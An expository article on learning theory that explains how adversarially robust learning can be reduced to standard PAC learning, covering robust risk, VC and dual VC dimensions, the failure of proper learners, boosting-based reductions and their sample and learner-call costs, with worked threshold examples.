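# Reductions from adversarially robust learning to standard learning, and how many learner calls they need

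## What a robustness reduction is and how its cost is counted

A robustness reduction is a procedure that turns an ordinary machine-learning algorithm into one whose predictions stay accurate when someone tampers with the inputs. It prepares datasets, runs the ordinary algorithm on each, and combines the resulting predictors into one, without altering the algorithm or examining how it works. Learning theory studies how many examples and how much computation a learning task requires, so the main questions about a reduction are how many times it must run the ordinary algorithm and how much data it needs.

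The tampering produces adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a trained predictor gets them wrong. Montasser (2023), in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*, mentions invisible noise that makes an image classifier err, and small stickers on traffic signs that mislead a self-driving car. Research on the problem goes back more than two decades, according to Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, although most of the interest dates from work on image classifiers between 2013 and 2015. Many of the defences that followed relied on heuristics, and stronger attacks later broke them, which led to interest in methods that come with a proof.

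### Robust risk

Each example (x, y) pairs an input x with its correct label y, which is either −1 or +1. For instance, x might be a medical image and y might record whether it shows a certain abnormality. Examples come from a distribution D that the learner does not know. A predictor h assigns a label to every input, and its ordinary error is the probability that h(x) ≠ y for a random example from D.

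Robustness adds one more object, the perturbation map U. For each input x it specifies a perturbation set U(x), which contains the inputs an adversary may substitute for x at test time. A common choice for images is the set of all images in which no pixel differs from the original by more than some small amount. The symbol |U| stands for the largest number of perturbations that any single input has. The robust risk of h is then

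R_U(h; D) = Pr over (x, y) from D [ h(z) ≠ y for at least one z in U(x) ].

A single misclassified perturbation in U(x) makes the whole example count as a mistake, because the adversary will find it. If U(x) contains only x itself, the robust risk equals the ordinary error, so ordinary learning is a special case.

The adversary in this definition acts only at test time, and the training set consists of m clean examples drawn independently from D. Learning from corrupted training data is a different problem, studied in work ranging from early models of "malicious" and "nasty" noise to current research on data poisoning. Montasser (2026) cites some of this work in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*.

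### Two points on a line

Threshold classifiers show how far error and robust risk can differ. The inputs are real numbers, and the threshold at t labels x as +1 if x ≥ t and −1 otherwise. The training set has a negative example at −3 and a positive example at +3. An adversary may shift each example by −1, 0 or +1, so |U| = 3.

A threshold at 2.5 classifies both training examples correctly. It is not robust, because the adversary can move the positive example from 3 to 2, which the threshold labels −1. If D puts probability 1/2 on each of the two examples, this threshold has error 0 and robust risk 1/2.

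The inflated dataset is the training set with every allowed perturbation of every example added under that example's label. It has at most m|U| points. In this example, it contains −4, −3 and −2 with the label −1, and 2, 3 and 4 with the label +1. Any threshold with −3 < t ≤ 3 fits the two original points, but only those with −2 < t ≤ 2 fit all six inflated points.

### Learning with a guarantee

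A hypothesis class H is a set of predictors used as the standard of comparison, such as all thresholds or all neural networks with a given architecture. The usual criterion of success is PAC learning, short for "probably approximately correct". A PAC learner for H has a sample size m(ε, δ) for every accuracy ε and failure probability δ. Given that many random examples, it returns a predictor with error at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the examples. The same sample size must work for every distribution on which some hypothesis in H has zero error. Robust PAC learning replaces error with robust risk in both conditions, so some hypothesis in H must have zero robust risk and the returned predictor must have robust risk at most ε.

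The realizable setting assumes that a perfect hypothesis exists. The agnostic setting drops this assumption and requires the learner's robust risk to be within ε of OPT, the lowest robust risk that hypotheses in H can reach.

Robust realizability is a stronger condition than ordinary realizability. Suppose the adversary on the line could shift each example by −3, 0 or +3. Then 0 would be a perturbation of both the negative and the positive example. No predictor could label 0 correctly for both examples, so OPT would be 1/2, even though many thresholds would still fit the original pair.

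Definitions of learning also differ in what the learner may return. A proper learner must return a member of H, while an improper learner may return something else, such as a majority vote over several members. In ordinary PAC learning, every learnable class can be learned properly. In robust learning, some learnable classes can only be learned improperly, and the reductions with the most general guarantees return majority votes.

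### The VC dimension and its dual

The number of examples needed to learn a class depends on how rich the class is. The standard measure of richness is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension d, the largest number of inputs that hypotheses in the class can label in every possible way. Thresholds have d = 1 because a single input can receive either label, but for two inputs a < b no threshold gives +1 to a and −1 to b. A class is PAC learnable exactly when d is finite, and in the realizable setting the best learners need on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε examples.

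The dual VC dimension, d*, swaps the roles of inputs and hypotheses. It is the largest number of hypotheses on which inputs can produce every pattern of answers. For thresholds, d* is also 1, because an input above the higher of two thresholds is also above the lower one, so one of the four patterns never occurs.

The values of d and d* can differ widely. *Communication Complexity of Universal Features* (Hu, Jayant and colleagues, 2026) includes the class of all labellings of a finite set as one of its worked examples. With eight inputs, this class has d = 8, but d* is only 3 because four hypotheses would need sixteen inputs to show all their patterns.

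The troublesome case for reductions is when the dual VC dimension d* is much larger than the VC dimension d. *An Agnostic Sample Compression Scheme for Squared Loss of Near-Linear Size* (2026) gives a simple example with 2^r numbered hypotheses and one input for every subset of the numbers. Hypothesis i answers "yes" on an input exactly when i belongs to that subset. Every pattern of answers across the hypotheses occurs on some input, so d* = 2^r. Labelling q inputs in every possible way takes 2^q hypotheses, so d is at most r, and in fact it equals r. For r = 10, d = 10 and d* = 1,024.

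The gap cannot grow much beyond that, because d* is always below 2^(d+1). Patrick Assouad proved this in 1983, and *Teaching and compressing for low VC-dimension* (2015) sketches the argument. If d* were at least 2^(d+1), inputs could produce every pattern of labels on some set of 2^(d+1) hypotheses. We can give each of these hypotheses a different binary string of length d + 1. Then, for each digit position, some input makes every hypothesis output the digit at that position in its string. These d + 1 inputs receive every possible labelling, which contradicts the VC dimension being d.

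*Dual VC Dimension Obstructs Sample Compression by Embeddings* (Chase, Chornomaz and colleagues, 2024) points out that some classes reach the maximum dual dimension of 2^(d+1) − 1. The classes known as hyperplane arrangements, however, have a dual dimension of only d + 1. For many classes used in practice, including linear predictors, the two dimensions are equal or at least polynomially related. The dual dimension matters here because it controls how many voters a majority vote needs.

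### Fitting the data, with and without an adversary

Empirical risk minimisation, or ERM, means returning a hypothesis in H with the fewest errors on the given data. For ordinary learning this simple rule is enough whenever d is finite. Its robust counterpart, RERM, returns a hypothesis in H that minimises

the number of examples (x, y) in the training set with h(z) ≠ y for some z in U(x).

On the line, ERM may return the threshold at 2.5, whereas RERM must return one with −2 < t ≤ 2. Adversarial training, which trains a neural network on attacked versions of its training data, is in effect a heuristic for RERM. But minimising robust mistakes on the training set does not always produce low robust risk on new examples, and Montasser shows that it can fail even for a class with d = 1.

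If some hypothesis fits every perturbation, running ERM on the inflated dataset is equivalent to running RERM on the original one. Otherwise, the two can select different hypotheses, because ERM minimizes the number of misclassified points and RERM minimizes the number of examples with at least one misclassified perturbation. Suppose each example has three perturbations. One hypothesis misclassifies all three perturbations of a single example, and another misclassifies one perturbation of each of two examples. ERM on the inflated dataset selects the second hypothesis over the first because it makes two errors instead of three. RERM selects the first because it fails on one example instead of two.

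### Majority votes and boosting

A majority vote gives an input the label that most of its voters give it. It can be wrong at a point only if at least half of the voters are wrong there, which makes it useful against an adversary. For example, if an input has three allowed perturbations and three predictors are each wrong on a different one, none of the predictors is robust at that input, but their vote is right on all three. A vote can also lie outside the class its voters come from. If every hypothesis in H labels exactly one input +1, the vote of three different hypotheses labels every input −1, which no hypothesis in H does.

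Boosting is a systematic way to obtain hypotheses that make mistakes on different points and combine them by majority vote. It keeps a weight on every data point and, in each round, runs the base learner (the ordinary algorithm) on a sample drawn according to the weights. It then lowers the relative weight of the points that the new hypothesis got right, so that the next sample concentrates on the others. The base learner only needs an error of at most 1/3 under the current weights. After a number of rounds proportional to the logarithm of the number of points, the majority vote is right on every point. Boosting is attractive for inflated datasets because multiplying the number of points by a thousand adds only a fixed number of rounds.

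### The definition of a reduction

Many working systems use standard learning algorithms without any guarantee of robustness. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2020), in *Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning*, therefore asked for a generic wrapper, which would take any such algorithm and a description of the perturbations, and learn robustly without changing the algorithm. Developers could then add robustness to a system without rebuilding it internally. The wrapper needs the learning algorithm, not just a single trained predictor, because it has to train repeatedly on new data.

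Their formal definition fixes a perturbation map U. A reduction B receives a training set S and black-box access to a base learner A, so B can use the hypotheses A returns but has no access to how A finds them. B makes T calls to A. For call t, it constructs a dataset L_t of m₀ labelled inputs and obtains the hypothesis h_t = A(L_t). After the last call, it outputs a predictor f, which need not belong to H. The calls may be adaptive, meaning that B may choose L_t based on h_1, …, h_(t−1), as boosting requires. The base learner may also be improper, provided that all the hypotheses it could return form a class of finite VC dimension. In that case, d and d* refer to this larger class.

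An ordinary learner can help in the realizable setting because some hypothesis has zero robust risk, and so labels every perturbation of the training examples correctly. Any dataset that B assembles from the inflated dataset is therefore realizable in the ordinary sense, and the base learner's ordinary guarantee applies to it.

A predictor can have a low error rate on the inflated dataset and still have a high robust error. If it errs on one perturbation of each example, its error rate on the inflated dataset is only 1/|U|, but every example counts as a robust mistake. One call to a PAC learner is therefore not usually enough, unless B requires an accuracy so high that the size of the call grows with |U|.

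As an example on the line, suppose A always returns a threshold that fits the points it receives. B first calls A on the original points, −3 and 3, and gets the threshold 2.5. It checks the perturbations, finds that this threshold mislabels 2, and calls A on −3 and 2. A now returns −2.5, which mislabels −2. B then calls A on −2 and 2, and A must return a threshold t with −2 < t ≤ 2, which is robust. B has made T = 3 calls with m₀ = 2. A single call on all six points of the inflated dataset would also have produced a robust threshold, with T = 1 and m₀ = 6.

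### Four costs

The number of calls a reduction makes is its oracle complexity, where an "oracle" is any procedure that can be called without seeing inside it. This number is hard to interpret without knowing which oracle is being called. An ordinary PAC learner is the weakest requirement. ERM is a particular kind of PAC learner, so a reduction that depends on it works with fewer algorithms. RERM already handles the perturbations itself, so ten calls to RERM are not equivalent to ten calls to an ordinary learner.

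Training examples are counted separately from learner calls. Their number, m, includes only the labelled examples drawn from D, not the points that B constructs from them. In the run above, m was 2 throughout, however many points A received. The natural benchmark is the number of examples that ordinary PAC learning needs. In 2026 Montasser and, independently, Hanneke and Shaeiri proved that robust learning in the realizable setting needs at most a constant factor more, whatever the perturbation map. Both results rely on calls to RERM, so they do not show that a reduction can achieve this bound with an ordinary learner.

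A reduction must also find out what the perturbations are. On the line, it can list them. For an image whose pixels may each vary within a continuous range, the list is infinite, so the reduction has to use queries instead. One natural query is whether a given predictor is robust on a given example. The answer is either "yes" or a perturbation that the predictor gets wrong. B's check of the threshold at 2.5 amounted to such a query, and the answer was the point 2. These queries are counted separately from calls to the base learner, and a reduction that makes few calls may still need many queries.

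Running time and memory also count, and both can be large even when a reduction makes few calls. In the general reduction of Montasser and colleagues, the number of calls grows only with the square of log |U|. But the basic form of the reduction has to store and reweight every perturbed copy of every example, which comes to a billion points for a thousand examples with a million perturbations each. Running time also depends on whether the calls can run in parallel. They can if a method fixes all its datasets in advance, but boosting has to make its calls one after another.

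Sébastien Bubeck and others showed in 2019 that, under plausible assumptions from complexity theory, some learning problems have an efficient ordinary learner but no efficient robust one. Any reduction for such a problem must therefore be slow overall, even if its base learner is fast.

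## Why fitting every perturbation of the training data is not enough

A learner that can list the perturbations can fit the inflated dataset with one ERM call, which in the realizable setting amounts to one RERM call. Whether the returned hypothesis also has low robust risk on new examples depends largely on the number of perturbations.

### When one call is enough

ERM works in ordinary learning because of uniform convergence. With enough training examples, all hypotheses in H simultaneously have training error close to their true error, so a hypothesis that fits the training set also has low true error. The argument carries over to robust learning if, for all hypotheses in H simultaneously, the share of training examples on which the hypothesis makes a robust mistake is close to its robust risk.

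To find out when this holds, theorists attach to each hypothesis h a function that records its robust mistakes:

ℓ_h(x, y) = 1 if h(z) ≠ y for at least one z in U(x), and 0 otherwise.

These functions make up the robust loss class of H. If this class has finite VC dimension, RERM robustly learns H from a number of examples roughly proportional to that dimension.

The dimension of the robust loss class can be larger or smaller than d. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, give an extreme case in which robust learning is easier than standard learning. H contains every predictor on an infinite set of inputs, so d is infinite, and the adversary may replace any input with any other. Every predictor that is not constant then makes a robust mistake on every example, so the learner only has to choose between the two constant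 predictors. In the realizable setting, one training example is enough to do this.

With finitely many perturbations, the robust loss class is never much richer than H. Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour (2022), in *Improved Generalization Bounds for Adversarially Robust Learning*, bounded its VC dimension by a constant times d log |U|. The short proof, which also appears in Attias (2024), *Advances in Robust Statistical Learning Theory*, counts patterns. Suppose the robust loss class produces every possible pattern of robust mistakes on n labelled examples, which makes 2^n patterns. The n examples have at most n|U| perturbations between them, and the labels that h gives to those points determine where h makes a robust mistake. H must therefore label the n|U| points in at least 2^n different ways. Sauer's lemma, a standard result about the VC dimension, limits the number of ways to (en|U|/d)^d,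 where e ≈ 2.718. Hence

2^n ≤ (en|U|/d)^d.

The left side doubles with every example, while the right side grows only as a fixed power of n, so n cannot be large. Solving for n gives a bound of order d log |U|. With d = 10 and |U| = 1,000, the inequality fails for every n above 153. Increasing |U| to a million raises this limit only to 260. *Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance* (2022) gives a slightly weaker bound, d log(d|U|), from the same argument with a rougher count of the labellings.

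One RERM call therefore learns robustly from about d log |U| / ε examples in the realizable setting, up to a factor of log(1/ε) and a term for the failure probability δ. In the agnostic setting, it needs about d log |U| / ε² examples. Montasser and colleagues had reached a similar dependence on |U| with an improper learner in 2019, but did not know whether RERM could match it. This bound showed that it could. Later proofs build on the bound, including those in *Agnostic Multi-Robust Learning Using ERM* (2023) and *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025).

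If each example has a few thousand perturbations, fitting all of them therefore needs only moderately more data than ordinary learning. The main drawback is that the learner must fit up to m|U| points in a single call.

The logarithm can also be large when the perturbations multiply across many coordinates. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values. An adversary who may move each value by up to 8 steps in either direction has up to 17^3,072 options, and the base-2 logarithm of that number is more than 12,500. If the values vary continuously, |U| is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

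### A class that no proper learner can learn robustly

With infinitely many perturbations, RERM can fail no matter how many examples it receives. Montasser and colleagues proved this for a class with d = 1, and their proof covers every proper learner. The difficulty comes from the choice of hypotheses, since the proof uses ordinary perturbation sets in which U(x) contains all points within a fixed distance of x.

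Two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are enough to show the idea. Both have the label +1, and they are so far apart that their perturbation sets do not overlap. Let p and q be two perturbations of x₁, and let r and s be two perturbations of x₂. The class consists of four hypotheses that output +1 everywhere except at the points in the second column.

| Hypothesis | Points with output −1 | Robust at x₁? | Robust at x₂? |
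|---|---|---|---|
| h₀₀ | none | yes | yes |
| h₁₀ | p | no | yes |
| h₀₁ | r | yes | no |
| h₁₁ | q and s | no | no |

All four patterns of robust mistakes occur, so the robust loss class has a VC dimension of at least 2. But d is still 1, because no pair of points receives all four labellings. q and s always have the same label, and no hypothesis labels both points of any other pair −1.

The construction extends to any number n of inputs. For each of the 2^n subsets of the inputs, the class has one hypothesis, which outputs −1 on one perturbation of each input in that subset. No other hypothesis labels those perturbations −1. The robust loss class then has VC dimension at least n, while d stays at 1.

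A rich loss class alone does not make every proper learner fail, so Montasser and colleagues start from 3m inputs and keep only the hypotheses that are non-robust on exactly m of them. The distribution D is uniform on 2m of the inputs, all labeled +1. The problem is realizable because one of the hypotheses they kept is non-robust only on the m inputs outside the support of D.

Take m = 2. There are six inputs and 15 hypotheses, each non-robust on two inputs, and D is uniform on four of the six. Suppose the training set contains two of those four. The learner cannot tell from the data which two of the other four inputs belong to D. A proper learner must return a hypothesis that is non-robust on two inputs, and its best choice is one whose two non-robust inputs are both unseen. On average over the possible choices of D, one of those two inputs belongs to D, so the expected robust risk is 1/4.

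The same calculation works for every m. A training set of m examples covers at most half of the 2m inputs in D. The returned hypothesis is non-robust on at least half of the remaining inputs, averaged over the possible choices of D. So for some D, the expected robust risk is at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Since the robust risk cannot exceed 1, it is then above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

RERM has no advantage over other proper learners here. Every hypothesis that is non-robust only on unseen inputs has zero robust error on the training set, so RERM may return any of them. Montasser points out that replacing the robust loss with a smoother surrogate, as practical training methods do, does not help either, because the learned predictor is still in H.

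For any single value of m, a learner would succeed with more data, because only one hypothesis remains once all 2m inputs have appeared. The last step of the proof therefore combines the classes for m = 1, 2, 3 and so on into one class, giving each its own set of inputs. Every hypothesis outputs −1 on the inputs that belong to the other classes, so a learner gains nothing by returning a hypothesis from the wrong class. The combined class still has d = 1. PAC learning requires one sample size that works for all distributions, but for every m the combined class includes a problem on which m examples are too few.

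### Where uniform convergence breaks down

The proof for finitely many perturbations compares 2^n patterns of mistakes with the number of ways to label n|U| points. This limits n only if |U| stays fixed while n grows. In the construction, each input needs a separate perturbation for every hypothesis that is non-robust there, which makes 2^(n−1) perturbations per input when all 2^n hypotheses are present. The number of points to label therefore grows exponentially with n, and Sauer's lemma then allows 2^n labellings even when d = 1.

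Taking the worst case over U(x) turns these scattered mistakes into a rich class of robust losses. The hypotheses differ only at isolated points, and all of them are correct on the clean inputs. But a mistake at any point of U(x) sets the robust loss at x to 1. Two hypotheses that err at unrelated perturbations of x₁ therefore both have robust loss 1 at x₁, and across many inputs the hypotheses' losses can form every pattern of 0s and 1s.

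The construction also shows that the log |U| in the finite bound is sometimes unavoidable for proper learners. With 3m inputs, it uses fewer than 2^(3m) perturbations per input, and every proper learner with only m examples fails on it. A proper learner can therefore need at least (log₂ |U|)/3 examples even when d = 1. For m = 100, the construction uses more than 10^80 perturbations of each input, which is too many to list but can fit in a continuous range.

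How much this matters for neural networks is uncertain. Montasser and colleagues designed their class for the proof and left open whether any network class of practical interest has the same property. But they had in mind an empirical puzzle that Ludwig Schmidt and others observed in 2018, that robust error can be much higher on test data than on training data even when ordinary error is similar on both.

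The impossibility theorem is one possible explanation, and a shortage of data is another. Schmidt et al. also studied mixtures of two Gaussian distributions in p dimensions, where ordinary learning needs only a constant number of examples but robust learning needs at least on the order of √p / log p. Robust learning is still possible in that setting with enough data.

### What an improper learner can do

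Taking a majority vote of any three different hypotheses avoids the failure on the 3m inputs. No two hypotheses output −1 at the same point, so the vote is +1 everywhere and has zero robust risk. This predictor is not in H.

Montasser and colleagues proved that an improper learner succeeds for every class of finite VC dimension and every perturbation map. It needs d·d*/ε examples, up to logarithmic factors and a term for δ. This number does not depend on |U|, so the guarantee also covers infinite perturbation sets. It is about d²/ε for linear predictors, where the dual dimension d* is proportional to d, and exponential in d for classes where d* is close to 2^(d+1).

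The learner runs RERM on every group of roughly d training examples. Boosting then selects from the resulting hypotheses a set whose majority vote is correct on every perturbation of the training set. About d* voters are enough to keep the vote correct, so roughly d·d* training examples determine the final predictor. A predictor that depends on so few examples and fits all the others has low robust risk on new data. Unlike the argument for RERM, this one does not require the robust loss class to have a finite VC dimension.

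The learner requires a prohibitive amount of computation. In 2026, Montasser estimated that it needs on the order of m^d RERM calls and m^(d·d*) further steps. With m = 1,000 and d = d* = 3, that is about a billion calls and 10^27 steps. In 2019, Montasser and colleagues acknowledged that the learner might not be practical and asked whether a polynomial number of calls to RERM, or even to ERM, could be enough. Bagging has since cut the number of RERM calls to about d*.

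### The first reductions to ERM

Reductions that needed only ERM already existed for finite perturbation sets. In 2015, Uriel Feige, Yishay Mansour and Robert Schapire gave one that treats learning as a repeated game against the adversary, for finite hypothesis classes. Attias and colleagues extended it to infinite classes in work that first appeared in 2018.

The sample size and the number of ERM calls these methods need both grow faster than the number of perturbations, |U|. In their 2020 paper on reductions, Montasser and colleagues put the sample size of the extended version at the order of |U| log |U| and the number of ERM calls at the order of |U| log² |U|. According to Attias, the guarantee for a training set of m examples takes 4m log |U| / ε² rounds, with one ERM call in each, so if m is proportional to |U| log |U|, the number of calls grows like |U| log² |U|. That expression is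 about 100,000 for a thousand perturbations and about 400 million for a million, before any factors for d and ε.

Part of the difference from the d log |U| bound comes from the goal of these reductions. They return a mixture of hypotheses and draw one at random for each prediction. The loss on an example is the probability of a wrong answer at the worst perturbation, and the mixture's loss must be within ε of the best mixture's. If the probability of error is below 1/2 at every perturbation, a majority vote weighted by the mixture's probabilities is also robust. The converse guarantee is much weaker, because the vote can be robust even when hypotheses with nearly half the weight are wrong at some perturbation.

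The loss of a mixture can take any value between 0 and 1, so counting yes-or-no patterns does not apply to it directly. Attias and colleagues instead bounded how strongly the losses of all possible mixtures can correlate with random noise. Their bound contains a factor of √|U|, which becomes a factor of |U| in the number of examples because the estimation error shrinks with the square root of the sample size. In the 2022 version, the sample size is d|U|/ε² times log(d|U|) raised to a power slightly above 3/2, plus a term for δ.

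A reduction that works for every class H of finite VC dimension and every perturbation map cannot always output a hypothesis in H, and the natural alternative is a vote over several hypotheses. The computation it needs must also not grow in proportion to |U|, which rules out a single ERM call on m|U| points as well as making as many calls as the early reductions do.

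## The general reduction from any base learner

The 2019 improper learner depends on RERM. In 2020, Montasser and colleagues showed how to replace RERM with a procedure built from an ordinary PAC learner. They boost the base learner on all perturbations of a small group of examples until a majority vote classifies every perturbation correctly. An outer boosting loop then combines many such votes, as the 2019 learner combined the hypotheses from RERM.

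The reduction works in the realizable setting when |U| is finite. It only requires the base learner to return, with probability at least 2/3, a hypothesis with error at most 1/3. The learner must do this on every distribution that some hypothesis in H fits perfectly, including distributions that put most of their weight on a few unusual perturbations.

Let S be the training set and S_U its inflated dataset. The reduction has five steps:

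1. List all the points in S_U and give them equal weight.
2. Draw n points from S_U at random according to the weights. Replace each point with the training example it is a perturbation of. The result is a small set L of original examples.
3. Run the procedure ZeroRobustLoss on L. It returns a predictor f_t that is right on every perturbation of every example in L.
4. Lower the relative weight of the points in S_U that f_t gets right, and go back to step 2. Stop after T rounds.
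5. Pick some of the predictors f_1, …, f_T at random and take their majority vote. If the vote is wrong anywhere on S_U, pick again. Otherwise, output it.

ZeroRobustLoss does much the same thing on a smaller scale. It inflates L, boosts the base learner A on the inflated points, picks some of the resulting hypotheses at random, and checks that their vote is correct on every inflated point. Only this procedure calls A.

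### The boosting rule

Both loops use α-Boost, an algorithm from Robert Schapire and Yoav Freund's 2012 book on boosting. On a dataset of N points, it runs for T = ⌈112 ln N⌉ rounds. If the hypothesis h_t from round t is wrong on more than 1/3 of the total weight, α-Boost draws a new sample and tries again. Otherwise, it updates the weight of every point (x, y):

new weight = (old weight / Z) × e^(−2α) if h_t(x) = y, and old weight / Z if h_t(x) ≠ y.

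Z is the number that makes the new weights add up to 1. The step size α stays the same throughout the run:

α = ½ ln(1 + √(2 ln N / T)).

Since T is about 112 ln N, the square root is about 0.134 for any N. This makes e^(−2α) about 0.88, so before normalisation, the points that h_t gets right keep about 88% of their weight.

In the example on the line, the inflated dataset has six points. Each starts with a weight of 1/6, or about 0.167, and α-Boost runs for 201 rounds. Suppose the first call returns the threshold at 2.5. It misclassifies only the point at 2, so its error is 1/6 and α-Boost accepts it. After the update, the five correctly classified points each have a weight of about 0.163, and the weight of the point at 2 has risen to about 0.185.

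If A kept returning the same threshold, α-Boost would accept it eight times. By the ninth round, the point at 2 would hold 35% of the weight, more than the permitted third. From then on, A would have to return something that labels 2 correctly.

After all T rounds, for every point, at least 5/9 of the hypotheses are guaranteed to label it correctly. In the example, this means at least 112 of the 201 hypotheses are correct on each of the six points.

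To see why, leave out the normalisation and let every point start with weight 1, so that the total is N. In each round, the correct points hold at least 2/3 of the total weight and lose about 11.8% of what they have. The total therefore shrinks to at most 0.9214 of its previous value. A point that c of the hypotheses get right ends up with weight 0.882^c, and a single point cannot weigh more than all the points together:

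0.882^c ≤ N × 0.9214^T.

Taking logarithms gives 0.1254c ≥ 0.0818T − ln N. Since ln N is at most T/112, c is at least 0.58T, which is more than 5/9 of T.

A bare majority would take fewer rounds. In a related 2019 argument, Montasser and colleagues used the larger step α = 1/8 and needed about 48 ln N rounds to get every point more than half of the votes. The 2020 reduction runs more than twice as long because it needs the extra margin of 1/18 between 1/2 and 5/9 to reduce the number of voters.

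### Reducing the number of voters

The vote of all T hypotheses is already right on every point. But T grows with ln |U|, so a predictor that keeps all of them becomes more complex as the number of perturbations grows, and its guarantee requires more training data. The reduction avoids this by keeping only v of the hypotheses, chosen at random.

At each point, at least 5/9 of the full set of hypotheses are right. The smaller vote is also right there if the share of correct hypotheses among the v chosen ones is less than 1/18 lower, because 5/9 − 1/18 = 1/2. This has to hold at all N points at once. The usual argument bounds the probability of failure at each point and adds up the bounds, which requires v to grow with ln N. For ten million points, this calculation gives a v of about 2,800, but boosting on that many points produces only 1,806 hypotheses, so the vote would not get any smaller.

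Moran and Yehudayoff (2015), in *Sample compression schemes for VC classes*, found an argument that does not depend on the number of points. They applied uniform convergence with the roles of inputs and hypotheses swapped, so the dual VC dimension d* replaces d. A random sample of order d*/γ² hypotheses is then enough to estimate the share of +1 answers to within γ for all inputs simultaneously, even if there are infinitely many inputs.

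With γ = 1/18, the number of voters is a constant times d*. The constant is not small, since 1/γ² is 324. A random choice of this many voters works with probability at least 2/3. The reduction can check the result and, if it fails, choose again without making more calls to A.

Moran and Yehudayoff used this step to prove that a suitable small set of voters exists. They obtained the large set it comes from with von Neumann's minimax theorem from game theory, and did not aim for an efficient procedure. *Sample Compression for Real-Valued Learners* (2018) pointed out that boosting can supply the large set, because it gives every point a clear majority. Montasser and colleagues use boosting this way in both of their loops.

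### Votes as the outer loop's hypotheses

ZeroRobustLoss returns a majority vote of about d* hypotheses. The outer loop boosts these votes, treating each as a single hypothesis. This works only if the class of all possible votes is not too rich.

The class of votes has VC dimension at most of order d·d*·log d*, by a 1989 result of Anselm Blumer and others on combinations of hypotheses. The outer loop also has to reduce its number of voters, so the proof needs a bound on the dual VC dimension of the votes too. Montasser and colleagues proved that for votes with v members, the dual VC dimension is at most of order d* log v.

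Their proof counts patterns, like the bound on the robust loss class for finite |U|. Take q different votes with v members each. They have at most qv members between them. By Sauer's lemma, inputs can produce at most (eqv/d*)^(d*) patterns of answers on that many hypotheses. The answers of the members settle the answers of the votes, so the votes cannot show more patterns than this. If inputs produce all 2^q patterns on the q votes, then

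2^q ≤ (eqv/d*)^(d*).

With d* = 10 and v = 100, this inequality fails for every q above 116, so the dual dimension rises by a factor of less than 12 even though each vote has 100 members. When v is of order d*, the bound is of order d* log d*, and the final predictor needs a number of voters of the same order.

### From perturbations back to training examples

The reduction's vote is now correct on every perturbation of every training example. This does not guarantee low robust risk on new examples, because RERM achieves the same on the training set and can still fail for a class with d = 1. The proof must therefore also use the fact that only a small part of the training set determines the predictor.

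This kind of argument is called sample compression. *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a learner that returns the smallest upright rectangle around the positive examples in a plane. At most four examples determine this rectangle, one for each side, so the learner could discard the others and still reconstruct it. If the rectangle also classifies the discarded examples correctly, they serve as a test that it has passed.

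Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth turned this idea into a bound on ordinary error in 1986. Montasser and colleagues showed in 2019 that the proof still works for robust risk. Suppose that k of the m training examples determine the predictor, and fix which k they are. The other m − k examples are then independent of it. If its robust risk is greater than ε, the probability that it is robustly right on all of them is at most (1 − ε)^(m−k). The learner chooses the k examples after seeing the data, so the proof must allow for every choice, and there are at most m^k of them in order. The probability that any of them leads to a bad predictor that looks perfect is therefore at most m^k (1 − ε)^(m−k). Setting this to δ shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

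R_U ≤ (k ln m + ln(1/δ)) / (m − k).

For example, if 100 out of 10,000 examples determine the predictor and δ = 0.05, its robust risk is at most 9.3%.

Step 2 replaces each drawn point with its original training example because the bound counts original examples. Suppose the outer loop on the line draws the point 2, which is a perturbation of the training example 3. The reduction puts 3 into L. ZeroRobustLoss then inflates L, which adds 2 and 4, and returns a vote that is right on all three points. The replacement therefore does not harm the boosting, since the vote is still right on every point that the outer loop drew. If n is of order d·d*·log d*, a vote that is right on all n drawn points can be expected to be wrong on less than a third of the total weight, as α-Boost requires.

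With the replacement, L alone determines f_t, and L contains at most n original examples. (The proof treats ZeroRobustLoss as a fixed function of L.) Without the replacement, n perturbed points would determine f_t, and each could be any of m|U| points, so ln m in the bound would become ln(m|U|). In the example with k = 100, the bound would rise from 9.3% to 16.3% for |U| = 1,000. For the small colour image with 17^3,072 perturbations, the bound would be far above 1 and so give no guarantee.

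Reducing the number of voters is just as important for removing the dependence on |U|. A vote of all T predictors would depend on nT training examples, and T grows with ln |U|. The reduced vote has only about d* log d* members, so it depends on about d·(d* log d*)² examples, regardless of |U|.

### The two bounds

Write K = d·d*²·log² d* for this number of examples. Montasser and colleagues proved that their reduction robustly learns H with

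m = O( (K/ε) log(K/ε) + log(1/δ)/ε ) training examples and

O( (log m + log |U|)² + log(1/δ) ) calls to the base learner.

Up to logarithmic factors, the sample size is d·d*²/ε. The number of calls contains a square because each of the two loops runs for a number of rounds proportional to the logarithm of the number of points. The log(1/δ) term accounts for repeated calls in rounds where A returns a hypothesis whose error is too large. This term is added rather than multiplied because the repetitions average out over many rounds.

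In both bounds, d and d* are the dimensions of the set of hypotheses that A can return. If A is improper, they can be much larger than those of H.

The 2019 learner needs only about d·d*/ε examples. The reduction needs about d* times as many because it replaces RERM with an ordinary learner. RERM returns a member of H, and about d examples are enough to determine a useful one. ZeroRobustLoss returns a vote, which belongs to a richer class, so each run needs about d·d* examples. For linear predictors, where d* is proportional to d, the sample size rises from about d²/ε to about d³/ε. For the class with d = 10 and d* = 1,024, d·d*² is more than ten million before the logarithms and the division by ε.

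In exchange, the number of calls no longer grows like m^d. The reduction's outer loop needs only one group of examples per round, and it finds these groups by sampling. Unlike the 2019 learner, the reduction cannot handle an infinite U. The 2019 learner first computes all its candidate hypotheses and then keeps one perturbation for each pattern of their predictions, so a finite dataset can replace an infinite one. The reduction cannot do this because the hypotheses A will return are not known in advance.

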